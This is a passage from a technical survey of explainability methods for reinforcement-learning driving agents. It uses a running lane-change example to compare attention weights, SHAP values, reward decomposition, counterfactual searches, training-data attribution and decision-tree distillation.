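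Some inputs are calculated from others. Manzour, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving*, point out that time to collision depends on the gap and the relative speed, so a high score for it may only reflect the effect of a slow vehicle ahead. In the running example, the 8 seconds to the truck can't change unless the gap or the relative speed changes too. Manzour and colleagues arrange the variables in a causal graph, use expert knowledge to rule out implausible links, and estimate how intervening on each variable would affect the prediction. Their model predicts what other vehicles will do and doesn't explain a planner's own choice. They also say that they don't claim to have established real-world causes.

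Even a realistic baseline has to suit the question. Removing the truck tests the effect of its presence, while replacing it with a car at the same distance travelling at 25 m/s tests the effect of its low speed. *Explaining a Machine-Learning Lane Change Model With Maximum Entropy Shapley Values* (2023) chooses its baseline for a different reason. It explains a lane-change model built from decision trees and sets the base value at the point where the model is most uncertain, partly on the grounds that the resulting explanations agree better with human intuition. That agreement is evidence that the explanations are plausible, but not that they are faithful to the model. An explanation should state its baseline, because +1.05 is hard to interpret without knowing that the comparison is with an empty road.

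### Attention weights

Some networks have an attention layer, whose weights set how much information the network takes from each vehicle. These weights are easy to print and look like a ready-made attribution. The agent in the running example has no attention layer, but the one that Wan and colleagues trained in 2024 does. Its input is a table with the same five columns as in the running example and seven rows, one for the ego vehicle and one each for the nearest vehicles ahead and behind in its own lane and the lanes on either side.

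The layer converts the ego vehicle's row into a list of numbers called a query, q. It converts every row, including the ego vehicle's, into a key, k, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. The weights are:

attention = softmax(q · Kᵀ / √d)

K contains all the keys, and d is the length of each key. The product measures how well each vehicle's key matches the query, and softmax turns the results into positive weights that sum to 1. If the scaled matches were 0 for the ego vehicle, 1 for a truck and 2 for a rear car, the weights would be 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The layer multiplies each value by its weight, adds the results and passes the sum to the rest of the network. A set of weights calculated this way is called a head, and a layer can have several.

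Since the weights are never negative, a weight of 0.67 can't show whether the rear car counted for or against moving left. A large weight may also have little effect if the value it multiplies is small or if later layers don't use it.

Wan and colleagues compared agents with one, two and four attention heads and chose the two-head agent, which earned the most reward. One head's weights reflected the positions of the surrounding vehicles, and the other's were concentrated on the vehicle ahead. In the ten seconds before lane changes, the weight on the leading vehicle in the target lane tended to be higher when that vehicle was closer. In one move from the right lane to the middle lane, the weight on the vehicle ahead in the middle lane rose and peaked during the lane change, while the weight on the vehicle ahead in the right lane fell.

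The paper then applied causal discovery, which infers possible cause-and-effect links from patterns in data. It calculated how the vehicles' attention weights varied together before each type of lane change, and tested whether the link between two vehicles disappeared after accounting for the others. For moves to the left, the graph linked the ego vehicle to the vehicles ahead and behind in the left lane. For moves to the right, the main link was to the vehicle ahead in the right lane. A second analysis compared the moment of the lane change with points five seconds before and after, and found links to the vehicles both ahead and behind in the target lane.

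The new information here is the link to the follower, which in the running example would be the car 30 m behind. But the analysis used only attention weights and didn't test whether moving or removing a vehicle changed the steering. Because the weights add up to 1, an increase in one vehicle's weight must reduce the total for the others, which can produce correlations on its own. Wan and colleagues report some spurious links in the first graph, yet conclude from the second that a causal relationship is firmly established. The evidence supports the weaker claim that these vehicles are good candidates for an intervention test.

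Adding attention also changed how the agent drove. In 100 test runs, the attention-based agents came within one second of a collision more often than the plain network did, although the two-head version travelled furthest without crashing. A developer who adds attention to make a planner easier to explain therefore needs to repeat all the safety tests on the new planner.

### When attention and SHAP disagree

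Bellotti, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2023) computed attention weights and SHAP values for the same highway-env agent in *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning (DRL)-Based Automated Driving Agent in Highway Simulations*. The agent makes high-level decisions, and its first layer is an attention layer. They examined the values over whole drives, moment by moment, and as averages over many drives. A companion paper, *Designing an Interpretability Analysis Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning (DRL) Agents* (2023), describes how the tool plots both measures on a map of the road around the car.

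According to the SHAP values, the distance along the road to the second-closest vehicle usually influenced the agent's actions most, followed by the distance to the third-closest. In the running example, the second-closest vehicle is the truck, since the rear car is 10 m nearer. During overtaking, the agent's own lane position also mattered. Attention, by contrast, was concentrated close to the ego vehicle.

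Bellotti and colleagues explain the difference by the network's structure. The attention layer comes first, and deeper layers make the decision using a wider stretch of road, which the researchers see as a valuable ability to anticipate. That is possible, but SHAP values also depend on the baseline. If the closest vehicle is nearly always at about the same distance, its contribution will usually be small, even if the agent would react sharply to a change in that distance. Either way, someone who looked only at the attention weights would have named different vehicles as important.

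The analysis also showed that the agent failed to overtake the last two vehicles near the end of a drive, arguably because there was no traffic further ahead to use as a reference. An engineer could test that explanation by adding a distant vehicle and checking whether the agent then overtakes. Averages over many decisions are good for finding such patterns, and *Attributation Analysis of Reinforcement Learning Based Highway Driver* (2022) likewise uses statistics from a very large set of decisions to explain a driving agent.

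### The dispute over attention

Language researchers began to dispute in 2019 whether attention weights explain anything. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared the weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word, and found no consistent correlation. They also shuffled the weights and searched for very different ones that left the output almost unchanged, which they often found. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reproduces an example in which a model had to work out where John travelled, and moving its attention to an irrelevant word barely affected the answer.

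Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that these results don't rule out attention as an explanation, because finding other weights that give the same answer doesn't prove that the model's own weights played no part in producing it. They proposed four tests for when attention can serve as an explanation. But *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that one of these tests suggested that attention isn't always faithful.

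Most of these experiments used text classifiers with a single attention layer, so they don't establish whether attention explains driving decisions. Wan and colleagues mention both sides and add their causal analysis because they don't consider attention sufficient. Bellotti and colleagues found a difference between attention and SHAP that resembles Jain and Wallace's first result. Jain and Wallace's second test would be easy to repeat on a driving agent. If an engineer swapped the attention weights of the truck and the rear car and the agent still moved left with nearly the same scores, the original weights would be a poor explanation of that decision.

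### From an important input to a reason

People can easily draw unsupported conclusions even from a correct attribution. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) studied saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. They found 46 claims based on such maps in 11 papers about reinforcement learning. Only three of the claims had further experimental evidence. They then tested three hypotheses of their own on agents that play Atari games, by changing the game itself instead of blurring pixels.

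In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The saliency map highlighted the area around a gap in the wall, but the strength of the highlighting depended on where the gap was. It weakened when the researchers moved the bricks left and strengthened when they moved them right. If the pattern had appeared because the agent had learned to aim the ball through such tunnels, as a popular belief holds, it should have followed the gap in both directions.

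The other tests used Amidar, a maze game with enemies. The displayed score was often highly salient, as if the agent used it as a guide. When the researchers altered the score in four ways, the agent's results worsened by different amounts, but the saliency hardly changed. Enemies also seemed to become more salient as they approached the player, but measurements over 1,000 frames showed no substantial correlation between saliency and distance. Moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect.

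Part of this criticism is weaker for an agent that receives a table of vehicles, because deleting a truck can leave an ordinary road, whereas blurring pixels can create images that the game would never show. The rest applies fully. A contribution of +1.05 is evidence that the truck affected the decision, but not that the agent recognised a slow vehicle and decided to overtake it. To test for that reasoning, an engineer could speed the truck up to 25 m/s at the same distance, or shift all three vehicles one lane to the right. An agent that had learned about slow vehicles in general should respond strongly to the first change and much less to the second.

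Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, respond to Atrey and colleagues by building experiments into the method. They total the saliency of each object's pixels, such as those of a ball, over a fixed set of images and track the totals throughout training. They then compare agents trained with different algorithms or rewards, check whether differences in saliency match differences in behaviour, and repeat the main results with other saliency methods. The method revealed strategies that the designers hadn't intended and agents that relied too heavily on redundant sensory information. Beylier and colleagues largely concede the original objection, accepting that saliency alone can't establish whether a policy uses a feature.

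This approach was tested on video games and simulated human movement, not driving, but it would also suit a lane-changing agent if the developers had saved copies of the agent during training. An engineer could give every copy the same input table and plot the rear car's contribution to the decision over the course of training. If that contribution stayed near zero until the last few thousand steps, the engineer would have a reason to test the finished agent with faster cars at many different distances behind it.

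## Asking why the agent chose this manoeuvre and not another

Shapley values divide the margin between left and keep among the vehicles on the road, but they don't show what the agent expected to gain or lose by moving left. People who question a lane change usually have an alternative in mind, such as staying behind the truck. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. Its example is a barn that catches fire. "Because it had oxygen in it" is correct but useless, since the neighbouring buildings also had oxygen and didn't burn. A cigarette thrown into the hay explains why only the barn burned. A contrastive explanation has to cite something that separates the fact from the foil, so the answer can change when the foil does.

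### Splitting the score by type of reward

With reward decomposition, the agent learns a separate score for each part of the reward, instead of one score per action, and adds them up before choosing. Suppose the designers in the running example rewarded speed, penalised collisions and charged a small cost for every lane change, which highway-env's default reward doesn't do. The agent's Q-values then break down as follows:

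| | Speed | Collision | Lane change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 9.6 | −1.0 | −0.2 | 8.4 |
| Keep | 8.4 | −0.3 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Right | 8.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 7.6 |
| Left minus keep | +1.2 | −0.7 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Left minus right | +1.4 | −0.6 | 0 | +0.8 |

The agent prefers moving left to keeping its lane because the extra 1.2 in speed reward outweighs the extra 0.7 in collision penalty and the 0.2 penalty for changing lanes. The lane-change penalty doesn't affect the choice between left and right because both moves incur it.

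Research also uses rewards of this kind. *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic* (2026) describes an agent that chooses every two seconds whether to move left, keep its lane or move right. It earns up to 1 for speed and loses 1 for every lane change.

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues proposed using such differences as explanations in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, a 2019 workshop paper. Since a reward can have ten or more parts, they also define a shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation. It contains the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages, plus the fewest disadvantages needed to show that each of those advantages was necessary. In the comparison of left with keep, the disadvantages total 0.9 and the speed advantage alone exceeds that, so the short answer is "for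 speed, despite a higher expected collision cost". Keep scores higher than right on all three parts, so there is no trade-off to report.

The parts have to forecast the same future, and this depends on how the agent learns them. After each step, the training target for part c is:

target_c = r_c + γ · Q_c(s′, a⁺)

Here r_c is the part's own reward for that step, and a⁺ is the action with the highest total score in the next state. An older method called HRA instead uses the next action that scores highest for each part separately. In a lane-changing agent, the speed part's forecast would then assume the fastest possible driving while the collision part's would assume the most cautious, and their sum would describe an impossible drive. Juozapaitis and colleagues saw this problem in a small grid world, where an HRA agent standing next to a treasure kept walking into a wall. The forecast for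 its "gold" part assumed that the agent would collect gold elsewhere first, and taking the treasure would have ended the game.

A correct breakdown of one step may not show what the agent intends. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot gripper that moves left when several objects lie to its left, so an observer can't tell which one it is going for. The paper avoids the problem by explaining larger actions, such as picking up a particular object. "Left" in the running example is a larger action than a steering command, but a speed advantage of 1.2 doesn't show whether the agent intends to overtake the truck and move back or to stay in the left lane for the next ten kilometres.

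### Why the trade-off doesn't justify the lane change

The breakdown is far more informative than the scores of 8.4 and 8.1 alone. It is also faithful in one important respect, because the agent adds these parts to get the scores it compares. But it shows only that the agent accepted a higher expected collision penalty to drive faster, which may well count against the lane change.

How much higher the risk was depends on the collision penalty the designers chose. Suppose the penalty is 50 and all of the extra 0.7 comes from a possible crash six seconds ahead, when a reward counts for 53% of its value. The agent's estimate then implies an additional crash probability of 0.7 / (50 × 0.53), or 2.6%. With a penalty of 500 it would be 0.26%, which is still about one additional crash in 380 such lane changes. If the estimate is right, an approval authority could hardly accept either figure.

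The collision column doesn't isolate the effect of the car behind, either. Part of the −0.7 may come from travelling faster for the next minute. An engineer could delete the rear car from the input table and see how much of the −1.0 disappears. The collision column also omits part of a crash's effect, because a crash ends the run and the lost speed rewards lower the speed score instead.

A contrast also needs a good value estimate for the rejected action, which is often the one the agent has tried least. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that training must include enough exploration to value these actions accurately. But if the agent learns the value of its exploratory driving, its scores will include crashes caused by random moves it no longer makes. *Energy-Efficient Autonomous Driving with Adaptive Perception and Robust Decision* (2025) notes that continuous states and actions form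 infinitely many combinations, so agents tend to misjudge Q-values and may learn to prefer poor actions. In the running example, an error of 0.3 in any one number is enough to produce a tie.

The zero for keep is worth checking for this reason. If the agent expected to keep its lane for one second and then move left, the later lane change would incur a penalty of 0.9 × 0.2, and the table would show −0.18. Either the agent expects to stay in the middle lane for a long time, or the estimate is wrong. Simulating the next few seconds would show which is true.

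Checks like this are probably where reward decomposition is most useful to engineers. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft and found that the HRA agent had positive scores for parts of the reward that can only be negative. They traced these scores to early errors by the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network's weights) that grew during training. A positive collision score in a driving agent would be the same kind of warning. The team also found that the agents that landed well based their decisions almost entirely on shaping rewards, which designers add as hints to speed up learning. Near the landing pad, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most, speed and distance to the pad determined the action.

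Some driving rewards are harder to split into parts. *DriveZero* (2026) multiplies six scores, including comfort, time to collision and position in the lane, so that a good score on one can't make up for a serious failure on another. It uses a fixed rule to divide the product among the six scores, based on how far each falls short, and uses these shares to train and diagnose the part of its system that estimates future reward. The shares add up exactly to the product, but a different rule would give different shares for the same driving. The reward doesn't include traffic-light violations, so the shares can't reflect them.

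### Changing the traffic until the choice flips

Reward decomposition has to be designed in before training starts, but an engineer can look for counterfactual situations with any finished policy. Suppose the engineer moves the rear car closer, one metre at a time, and the agent first keeps its lane when the car is 26 m behind. The engineer can then answer, "It would have stayed in lane if the car had been 26 m behind instead of 30 m." Anyone can compare that answer with a standard, such as the 51 m that MOBIL required with the original driver model.

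The choice might also change if the truck travelled at 22 m/s instead of 20 m/s. Whether 4 m or 2 m/s is the smaller change depends on how one weighs distance against speed, and facts about the agent can't determine that weighting.

Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, make this choice explicit. The user describes the situation with discrete variables, and moving a number up or down one step, or switching a category, counts as one unit of change. The program starts from the actual state and checks every state one unit away. It continues outward from each state in which the agent still picks the same action. These same-action states form the robustness region, and the nearest states with a different action are the minimal counterfactuals. The program runs the policy itself on every state it checks, so it doesn't need an approximation of the policy.

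They tested this on a simulated taxi that collects passengers on a grid. For a fully trained agent about to pick up a passenger, the region contained only three states, which differed in the passenger's destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger by one step changed the action. The region for one decision to drive south had 125 states. A small region can therefore be a good sign when an action is right only under precise conditions. Pulling out in front of a faster car is such an action. If an agent still moved left with the car 5 m behind, its choice would be robust but dangerous.

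The search could work for a lane change if an engineer varied only the two gaps and three speeds in the example. Trying 20 values for each would give 3.2 million states, which is feasible for a small network, but varying all 25 inputs would give too many states to search.

A state close to the original may never occur in traffic. Elashkin and Grumberg acknowledge that their states need not be reachable from the original one. An answer to "why left?" that depends on a truck instantly jumping 15 m describes the network correctly but is of little use to an investigator who wants to know what could have gone differently.

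*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) addresses this question with EARL, a Python library that offers several counterfactual methods through one interface. One of them, GANterfactual-RL, trains a network on recorded states to turn a state where the agent takes one action into a realistic-looking state where it takes another. The others are variants of RACCER, which searches through states the simulator can reach. It favours counterfactuals that are few actions away, likely under the agent's own policy and reliably reachable despite chance events. RACCER-Advance searches forward from the present state, while RACCER-Rewind goes back a few steps to find what would have had to happen differently. An investigator would probably find RACCER-Rewind more useful, since it might show that the agent would have chosen another manoeuvre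 if the ego vehicle had slowed down three seconds earlier.

The test case was a simulated bike-sharing system with five stations, not a car. On 100 selected states, the methods compared as follows:

| Method | Time per explanation | Counterfactuals that passed the plausibility test |
|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | Under 1 millisecond, after many hours of training | 82% |
| RACCER (tree search) | 191 seconds | 100% |
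| RACCER-Advance | 35 seconds | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | 71 seconds | 100% |

The 100% is expected, because these methods only visit states that the simulator produces. The plausibility test was also lenient, checking just three conditions, such as whether a station held more bikes than it had room for. Nearly one in five generated states still failed it, and a traffic generator could make similar mistakes, such as placing two cars in the same space. The searches, however, are much too slow for a safety driver and need a simulator that can return to any intermediate state. Gajcin and colleagues didn't test whether the explanations helped anyone.

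### Simulating the manoeuvre the agent rejected

An engineer can also leave the traffic as it is and change the action. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, did this in highway-env with a method called COViz. At each moment of a simulated drive, the program forces the agent to take its second-best action, lets it follow its normal policy for the rest of a seven-step sequence, and then returns to the original moment. A video shows both outcomes together, with a red car following the alternative path. In the running example, the red car would stay in the middle lane.

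Amitai and colleagues trained three agents with the same input size and hidden layers as the network in the running example. All three earned rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and using the right-most lane, but in different proportions. One earned 8 for the right-most lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speed. Participants recruited online watched four scenes per agent and judged which of two rewards carried more weight for the agent. The program had picked the scenes in which the two outcomes differed most in value after the simulated steps.

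In the first study, each person saw one kind of explanation. In the second, each person saw all three kinds, one for each agent. The percentages are the average share of correct answers, after the researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly:

| What participants saw | First study (115 people) | Second study (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes without further explanation | 31% | Not tested |
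| COViz videos | 42% | 40% |
| Reward decomposition | 45% | 48% |
| Both together | 64% | 63% |

In both studies, combining the bars with the video worked significantly better than using either alone, and the two methods did not differ significantly from each other. Amitai and colleagues conclude that the methods complement each other, since the bars show what the agent values and the video shows what happens as a result.

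That is plausible, but the video wasn't the only difference. People who saw only reward decomposition got bars for the chosen action, while those who saw the combined version got bars for both actions, so some of the improvement may come from the extra bars and not from the video. The paper also describes both single methods as better than random guessing. If the questions had only two possible answers, as the paper's example suggests, guessing would score 50%, and neither method reached that.

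Participants' preferences were nearly the reverse of their results. In the second study, 57% ranked the COViz videos first and 53% ranked the combination last, which one person called "too confusing". Satisfaction ratings didn't differ significantly between conditions, so asking passengers which explanation they like would be a poor way to choose one.

The study tested whether people could recognise an agent's general preferences, which is different from judging one lane change. Every agent received a penalty for collisions, but the decomposition had no separate bar for them, so nobody in the study saw the trade-off between speed and crash risk that is central to the running example.

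### How long to hold the alternative, and who else is on the road

COViz forces only a single action, so if the agent stays in lane for one second and then moves left anyway, the two videos look almost the same. Amitai and colleagues had this problem when they selected scenes by the gap between Q-values, because the agents quickly returned to their original path. Like the margin of 0.3, such a comparison shows only the effect of a short delay, but the person asking probably wanted to know why the agent overtook at all.

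*TalkToAgent* (2025) lets the user hold the alternative action for a chosen period, change the agent's general behaviour or replace the policy. It can then add up each part of the reward separately along both simulated paths. For a lane change, this would give a breakdown like the one above without relying on the agent's own forecasts.

The alternative has to be chosen carefully. In highway-env, the keep action leaves the target speed unchanged, so repeating it for ten seconds at 25 m/s would make the ego vehicle hit the truck after eight. Almost any lane change looks sensible compared with a collision. A fairer alternative would forbid lane changes but let the agent slow down.

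Saulières found only six works that compare an agent's whole sequence of actions with a counterfactual one. Most compare the two sequences' rewards, but one compares their types of risk, which would be more useful to an investigator.

Every simulated outcome also depends on the model used for the other drivers. The invented lane change could look reckless in a video where the driver behind follows the original IDM, but ordinary if that driver follows the corrected model.

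The agent also trained among simulated drivers. If they always braked in time, cutting in rarely led to a crash, and the agent learned to give it a low collision risk. Rerunning the decision in the same simulator would then seem to confirm that estimate, because the simulated drivers would again brake in time. An engineer should at least repeat the comparison with several driver models, including one that reacts late.

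### Continuous steering and repeated behaviour

An agent that controls the steering and throttle directly has no second-best action to force, only slightly different steering at every moment. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, look for a whole sequence of actions that would have earned more reward while staying as close as possible to the original. They measure the distance between the two sequences as:

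D = Σ |aᵢ − a′ᵢ| / (|aᵢ| + δ)

Here aᵢ is the original action at step i, a′ᵢ is the alternative, and δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The method trains a second policy on the usual reward, minus a penalty for this distance at the end of each sequence. The user can also set what happens in certain states. In a car, that could keep a runtime safety rule in force while the method varies everything else.

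Dong and colleagues tested the method on insulin dosing for simulated diabetes patients and on a lunar lander. For the lander, it found a better sequence in 81% of test cases in a single environment, compared with 61% when they reran the original policy. There were only 12 test sequences, and driving appears in the paper only as future work.

The distance measure may also be poorly suited to driving. With δ at 0.01, changing the steering from 0 to 0.1 counts as a distance of 10, while changing it from 0.5 to 0.6 counts as about 0.2. A car keeping its lane steers close to 0, so almost any lane change would seem distant by this measure. The method shows what would have scored better, which may help to criticise a manoeuvre but doesn't explain why the agent chose it.

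Rachum and colleagues argue that explanations often need to account for a habit rather than a single choice. Their example is an imagined music service that plays *The Final Countdown* in response to 10% of requests. They propose to express a behaviour as one number calculated from the policy, such as the average probability that the car moves left, taken over a fixed set of saved situations in which a faster car is close behind in the left lane. An engineer who wants to know why the car keeps cutting in can then ask why this number is high, and calculate how it responds to each weight in the network.

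An approval authority could use such a number, but so far it is only a proposal. Rachum and colleagues built a version of highway-env for such calculations and describe how three existing explanation methods could use the number, but they didn't implement any of the methods. One of these methods would estimate which training records raised or lowered the number.

### Tracing a preference back to training

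An agent prefers changing left to keeping its lane because of what happened when it tried each in training. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) trace such preferences to "bad experiences", the training steps in which something went wrong, such as a collision, leaving the road or failing to yield to a pedestrian. Their agent drives a 232 m loop with four junctions, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian in the CARLA simulator. Every 0.2 seconds it picks one of nine combinations of steering and pedals.

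The agent is tabular, meaning it stores its Q-values in a table with an entry for each combination of situation and action. Irfan and colleagues logged every update to the table, so they could replay the updates in the same order from the same initial values and leave some out. They compared the full replay with one that skipped all the bad experiences and one that kept them but removed their penalties.

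On the complete driving task, the fully trained agent reached the goal from 33 of 40 test starts, and neither altered version reached it from any. The effect varied in earlier training stages. On the loop without obstacles, the unaltered agent succeeded from 40 starts, the version without the bad experiences from 27, and the version without their penalties from 9. Removing only the penalty can do more harm because the agent still records the progress it made before the mishap and may come to favour the action that led to it. In three simpler stages, the versions differed by at most two starts.

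The result for the complete task, 33 against 0, is less decisive than it looks. Bad experiences made up 22% of the updates at that stage, and Irfan and colleagues didn't test removing an equal number of ordinary updates. Some of the damage may come just from losing so much training.

Their explanations of individual decisions are more specific. They took moments shortly before an altered version of the agent failed, when the fully trained agent would have acted differently, and searched for the smallest group of bad experiences that accounted for the difference. Removing that group, or its penalties, changed the trained agent's choice in all 47 decisions, and in 46 of them the agent switched to the action that the failing version had taken. For 25 decisions, removing a single experience was enough. Removing the same number of unrelated bad experiences never changed the choice. Ordinary experiences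 sometimes mattered too. In 26 decisions, the agent had ordinary experiences of the rejected action, and removing them changed its choice in 6.

In one case, the agent steered left and braked where the failing version drove straight on with the throttle open. The explanation was that in training episode 435, driving straight on from the same state had taken the car off the road. The agent preferred left by 6.14 with that experience in the log, but preferred straight on by 1.49 when the experience was removed. When only its penalty was removed, the agent still preferred left, by 0.48. The penalty accounted for most of the preference, and the early end of the episode and the ordinary reward for that step accounted for the rest.

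An engineer can look up episode 435 and judge whether it was a sensible lesson for the agent, but can't do that with only a score of 8.4. It is less certain that such lessons affect the agent's driving. Irfan and colleagues let the altered version drive up to the explained decision and then handed control to the trained agent. The trained agent reached the goal in three of nine valid cases, and in none after they removed the explaining experiences. In the other six cases, the handover came too late for it to reach the goal.

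Many of the agent's preferences were also slight. On the complete task, the median gap between the scores of its two best actions was 0.009, so a small edit to the log could easily reverse a choice. In 5 of the 47 decisions, the agent had never updated its score for the action it chose. Irfan and colleagues also trained each stage only once, and their explanations describe the effect of editing a fixed log. If the agent had actually stayed on the road in episode 435, its later experiences would have been different.

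The exact replay works only because the agent has a small table. In a deep Q-network, each update changes weights that affect many situations, so removing a single step from the log can alter the rest of training in unpredictable ways. The network in the running example is quick to train, so an engineer could try a crude version of the replay by retraining it several times from the saved steps, with and without the crashes that followed a late lane change, and checking whether removing the crashes changes the margin of 0.3 by more than changing the random seed does.

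## Replacing the network with a decision tree that can be read

The methods described so far leave the network in charge and analyse it from outside. An engineer can instead build a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. A small invented tree for the running example might contain two tests:

1. Is the ego vehicle closing on a vehicle ahead in its lane at more than 3 m/s? If not, keep the lane.
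2. Is the nearest car behind in the left lane more than 26 m away? If so, move left. If not, keep the lane.

In the invented lane change, the closing speed is 5 m/s and the rear gap is 30 m, so this tree also moves left.

Engineers can produce a readable decision tree in two ways. Distillation trains a tree to imitate a trained network. In direct training, the tree controls the car in a simulator while reinforcement learning adjusts the tests at its branches, so there is no network policy to copy.

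### Distilling a network with VIPER

The simplest form of distillation records the network's driving and fits a tree to the recorded decisions. The tree then drives badly after its first mistake, because it ends up in situations that the network never got into. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, deal with this problem in a method called VIPER, which works in rounds:

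1. Collect states. The network drives in the first round, and the latest tree drives in every later one, so the data include the results of the tree's own mistakes.
2. Ask the network which action it would take in each of these states.
3. Give each state a weight that reflects how costly a wrong action could be there.
4. Draw a sample from the states of all rounds so far, favouring those with high weights, and fit a tree to it with a standard algorithm.
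5. Repeat, then keep the tree that performs best in testing.

The weight of a state s is the difference between the network's highest and lowest Q-values:

weight(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

If the lowest value in the running example is 6.4, for speeding up behind the truck, the weight is 8.4 − 6.4 = 2.0. If the highest and lowest of the five values on an empty road differed by 0.2, the truck example would be sampled ten times as often as the empty road. For networks that output probabilities, such as those trained with PPO, VIPER uses each action's log probability instead of its Q-value.

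The weighting keeps trees small. To play the Atari game Pong perfectly, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (tests and endpoints together), while the same procedure without weights needed 7,967. But the weight depends on how bad the worst action is, not on the difference between moving left and keeping the lane. In the running example, wrongly keeping the lane would reduce the expected reward by only 0.3. VIPER can therefore produce a tree that gets nearly as much reward as the network but changes lanes at different moments.

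Step 2 also requires running the network on new states. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, point out this drawback and work from a fixed set of recorded runs instead. They fit a weighted sum of the inputs, not a tree, and focus the fit on states where one action was much better than the others. They tested the method on standard control problems and financial trading. An investigator who had only a manufacturer's recordings would need a method like this.

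### What someone can prove about a tree

Each path through a tree covers a definite range of inputs. To prove that a tree never outputs "left" when a car is less than 15 m behind, a program can check every path that ends in "left" to see whether it allows a rear gap below 15 m. In the small tree above, only one path ends in "left", and it requires a gap of more than 26 m. The proof covers every possible input, including traffic that nobody has simulated.

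A program can also calculate exactly how far the inputs can change before the tree picks another action. Bastani and colleagues did this for five states in Pong, and each took just under three seconds. For a comparable neural network, a verification tool took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had produced no result for the fifth after an hour.

Proving that a policy never causes a crash is harder because it requires a model of what each action leads to. Bastani and colleagues could do this for a simplified Pong with known physics. Their program found a flaw in a 31-node tree that had played perfectly in every test: when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. They added one condition at the top of the tree to fix this, then proved that the tree never loses. A similar proof for a lane change would hold only if the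 driver behind behaved as assumed, which is also true of MOBIL's safety test.

Any such proof applies only to the tree. Bastani and colleagues note that the original network didn't have the flaw they found in the tree, but that they couldn't tell whether it had others.

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, try to bridge this gap for groups of five to seven simulated drones. They distilled the drones' networks into trees and checked the trees with a program that calculates the probability of events in a model. The trees met 16 of 18 requirements, including a 1% limit on the probability of a collision, which was calculated at 0.3%. Farooq and Iqbal then simulated the original networks, and the results differed from those for the trees by less than 0.6 percentage points. That tolerance alone would be too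 loose for a 0.3% risk, but the collision figures for seven drones were much closer, at 0.41% and 0.38%. The agreement is good evidence about the networks, but it comes from sampling and proves nothing about rare situations that the simulations missed.

### Why 98% fidelity can explain no lane changes

Papers on distillation usually report fidelity, the share of decisions on which the tree agrees with the network. An agent that decides once a second makes 3,600 decisions an hour. If 1% of them are lane changes, that is 36 an hour. Two invented surrogates show what the average hides:

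| Surrogate | Network's lane changes it reproduces | Lane changes it adds | Disagreements per hour | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "keep lane" | 0 of 36 | 0 | 36 | 99% |
| Tests gaps and speeds | 34 of 36 | 70 | 72 | 98% |

The first surrogate has higher fidelity than the second but can't explain any lane changes. The second disagrees with the network 72 times an hour, twice as often as the network changes lanes. Someone who knew only that the tree's fidelity was 98% couldn't tell whether it had reproduced nearly all the lane changes or none.

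Judging policies by agreement can even favour the worse driver. Bastani and colleagues prove this with an agent in a corridor. The best policy walks left and takes a turning just before the end, where it collects the full reward. A slightly smaller reward lies at the right-hand end. A policy that always walks left agrees with the best one everywhere except at the turning but earns nothing, like a car on a motorway that stays perfectly in its lane and misses its exit. A policy that always walks right earns nearly the full reward, even though it disagrees with the best one almost everywhere.

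A developer should therefore report fidelity for lane changes separately, giving both the share of the network's lane changes that the surrogate reproduces and the share of the surrogate's lane changes that match the network's. For the second surrogate, these figures are 94% and 33% (34 of 104). Both are also worth reporting separately for left moves, right moves, and risky situations, such as when a faster car is close behind.

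It also helps to report what the disagreements cost:

cost of a disagreement = max Q(s, a) − Q(s, tree's action)

In the running example, keeping its lane would give the tree a loss of 0.3, and speeding up towards the truck would give it a loss of 2.0. Bastani and colleagues show that if the Q-values are exact, the average loss over the states the tree visits measures how much reward is given up by letting the tree drive. The developer therefore has to measure the loss with the tree in control, as well as on the network's recorded drives.

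Even if the tree and the network agree on every action, the tree may not show the network's reasons. A tree with the single test "Is there a truck ahead?" would match the agent's decisions in all four combinations of truck and rear car examined earlier, but it would ignore the rear car, which counted against moving left. An engineer could expose the omission by moving the rear car to 20 m. The network would then keep its lane, but the tree would still move left.

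### A tree that drives and a tree that describes

If the tree controls the car, the tests along its path produced the decision, and how well the tree drives matters more than its fidelity to any network, which is now irrelevant. If the network controls the car and the tree only describes it, the tree's tests are a hypothesis about the network. An investigator would first have to check that the two agreed on the decision in question, then test the hypothesis by changing the traffic in the network's input. A developer could have the car run both and record every disagreement, so that nobody later uses the tree to explain a decision it would not have made.

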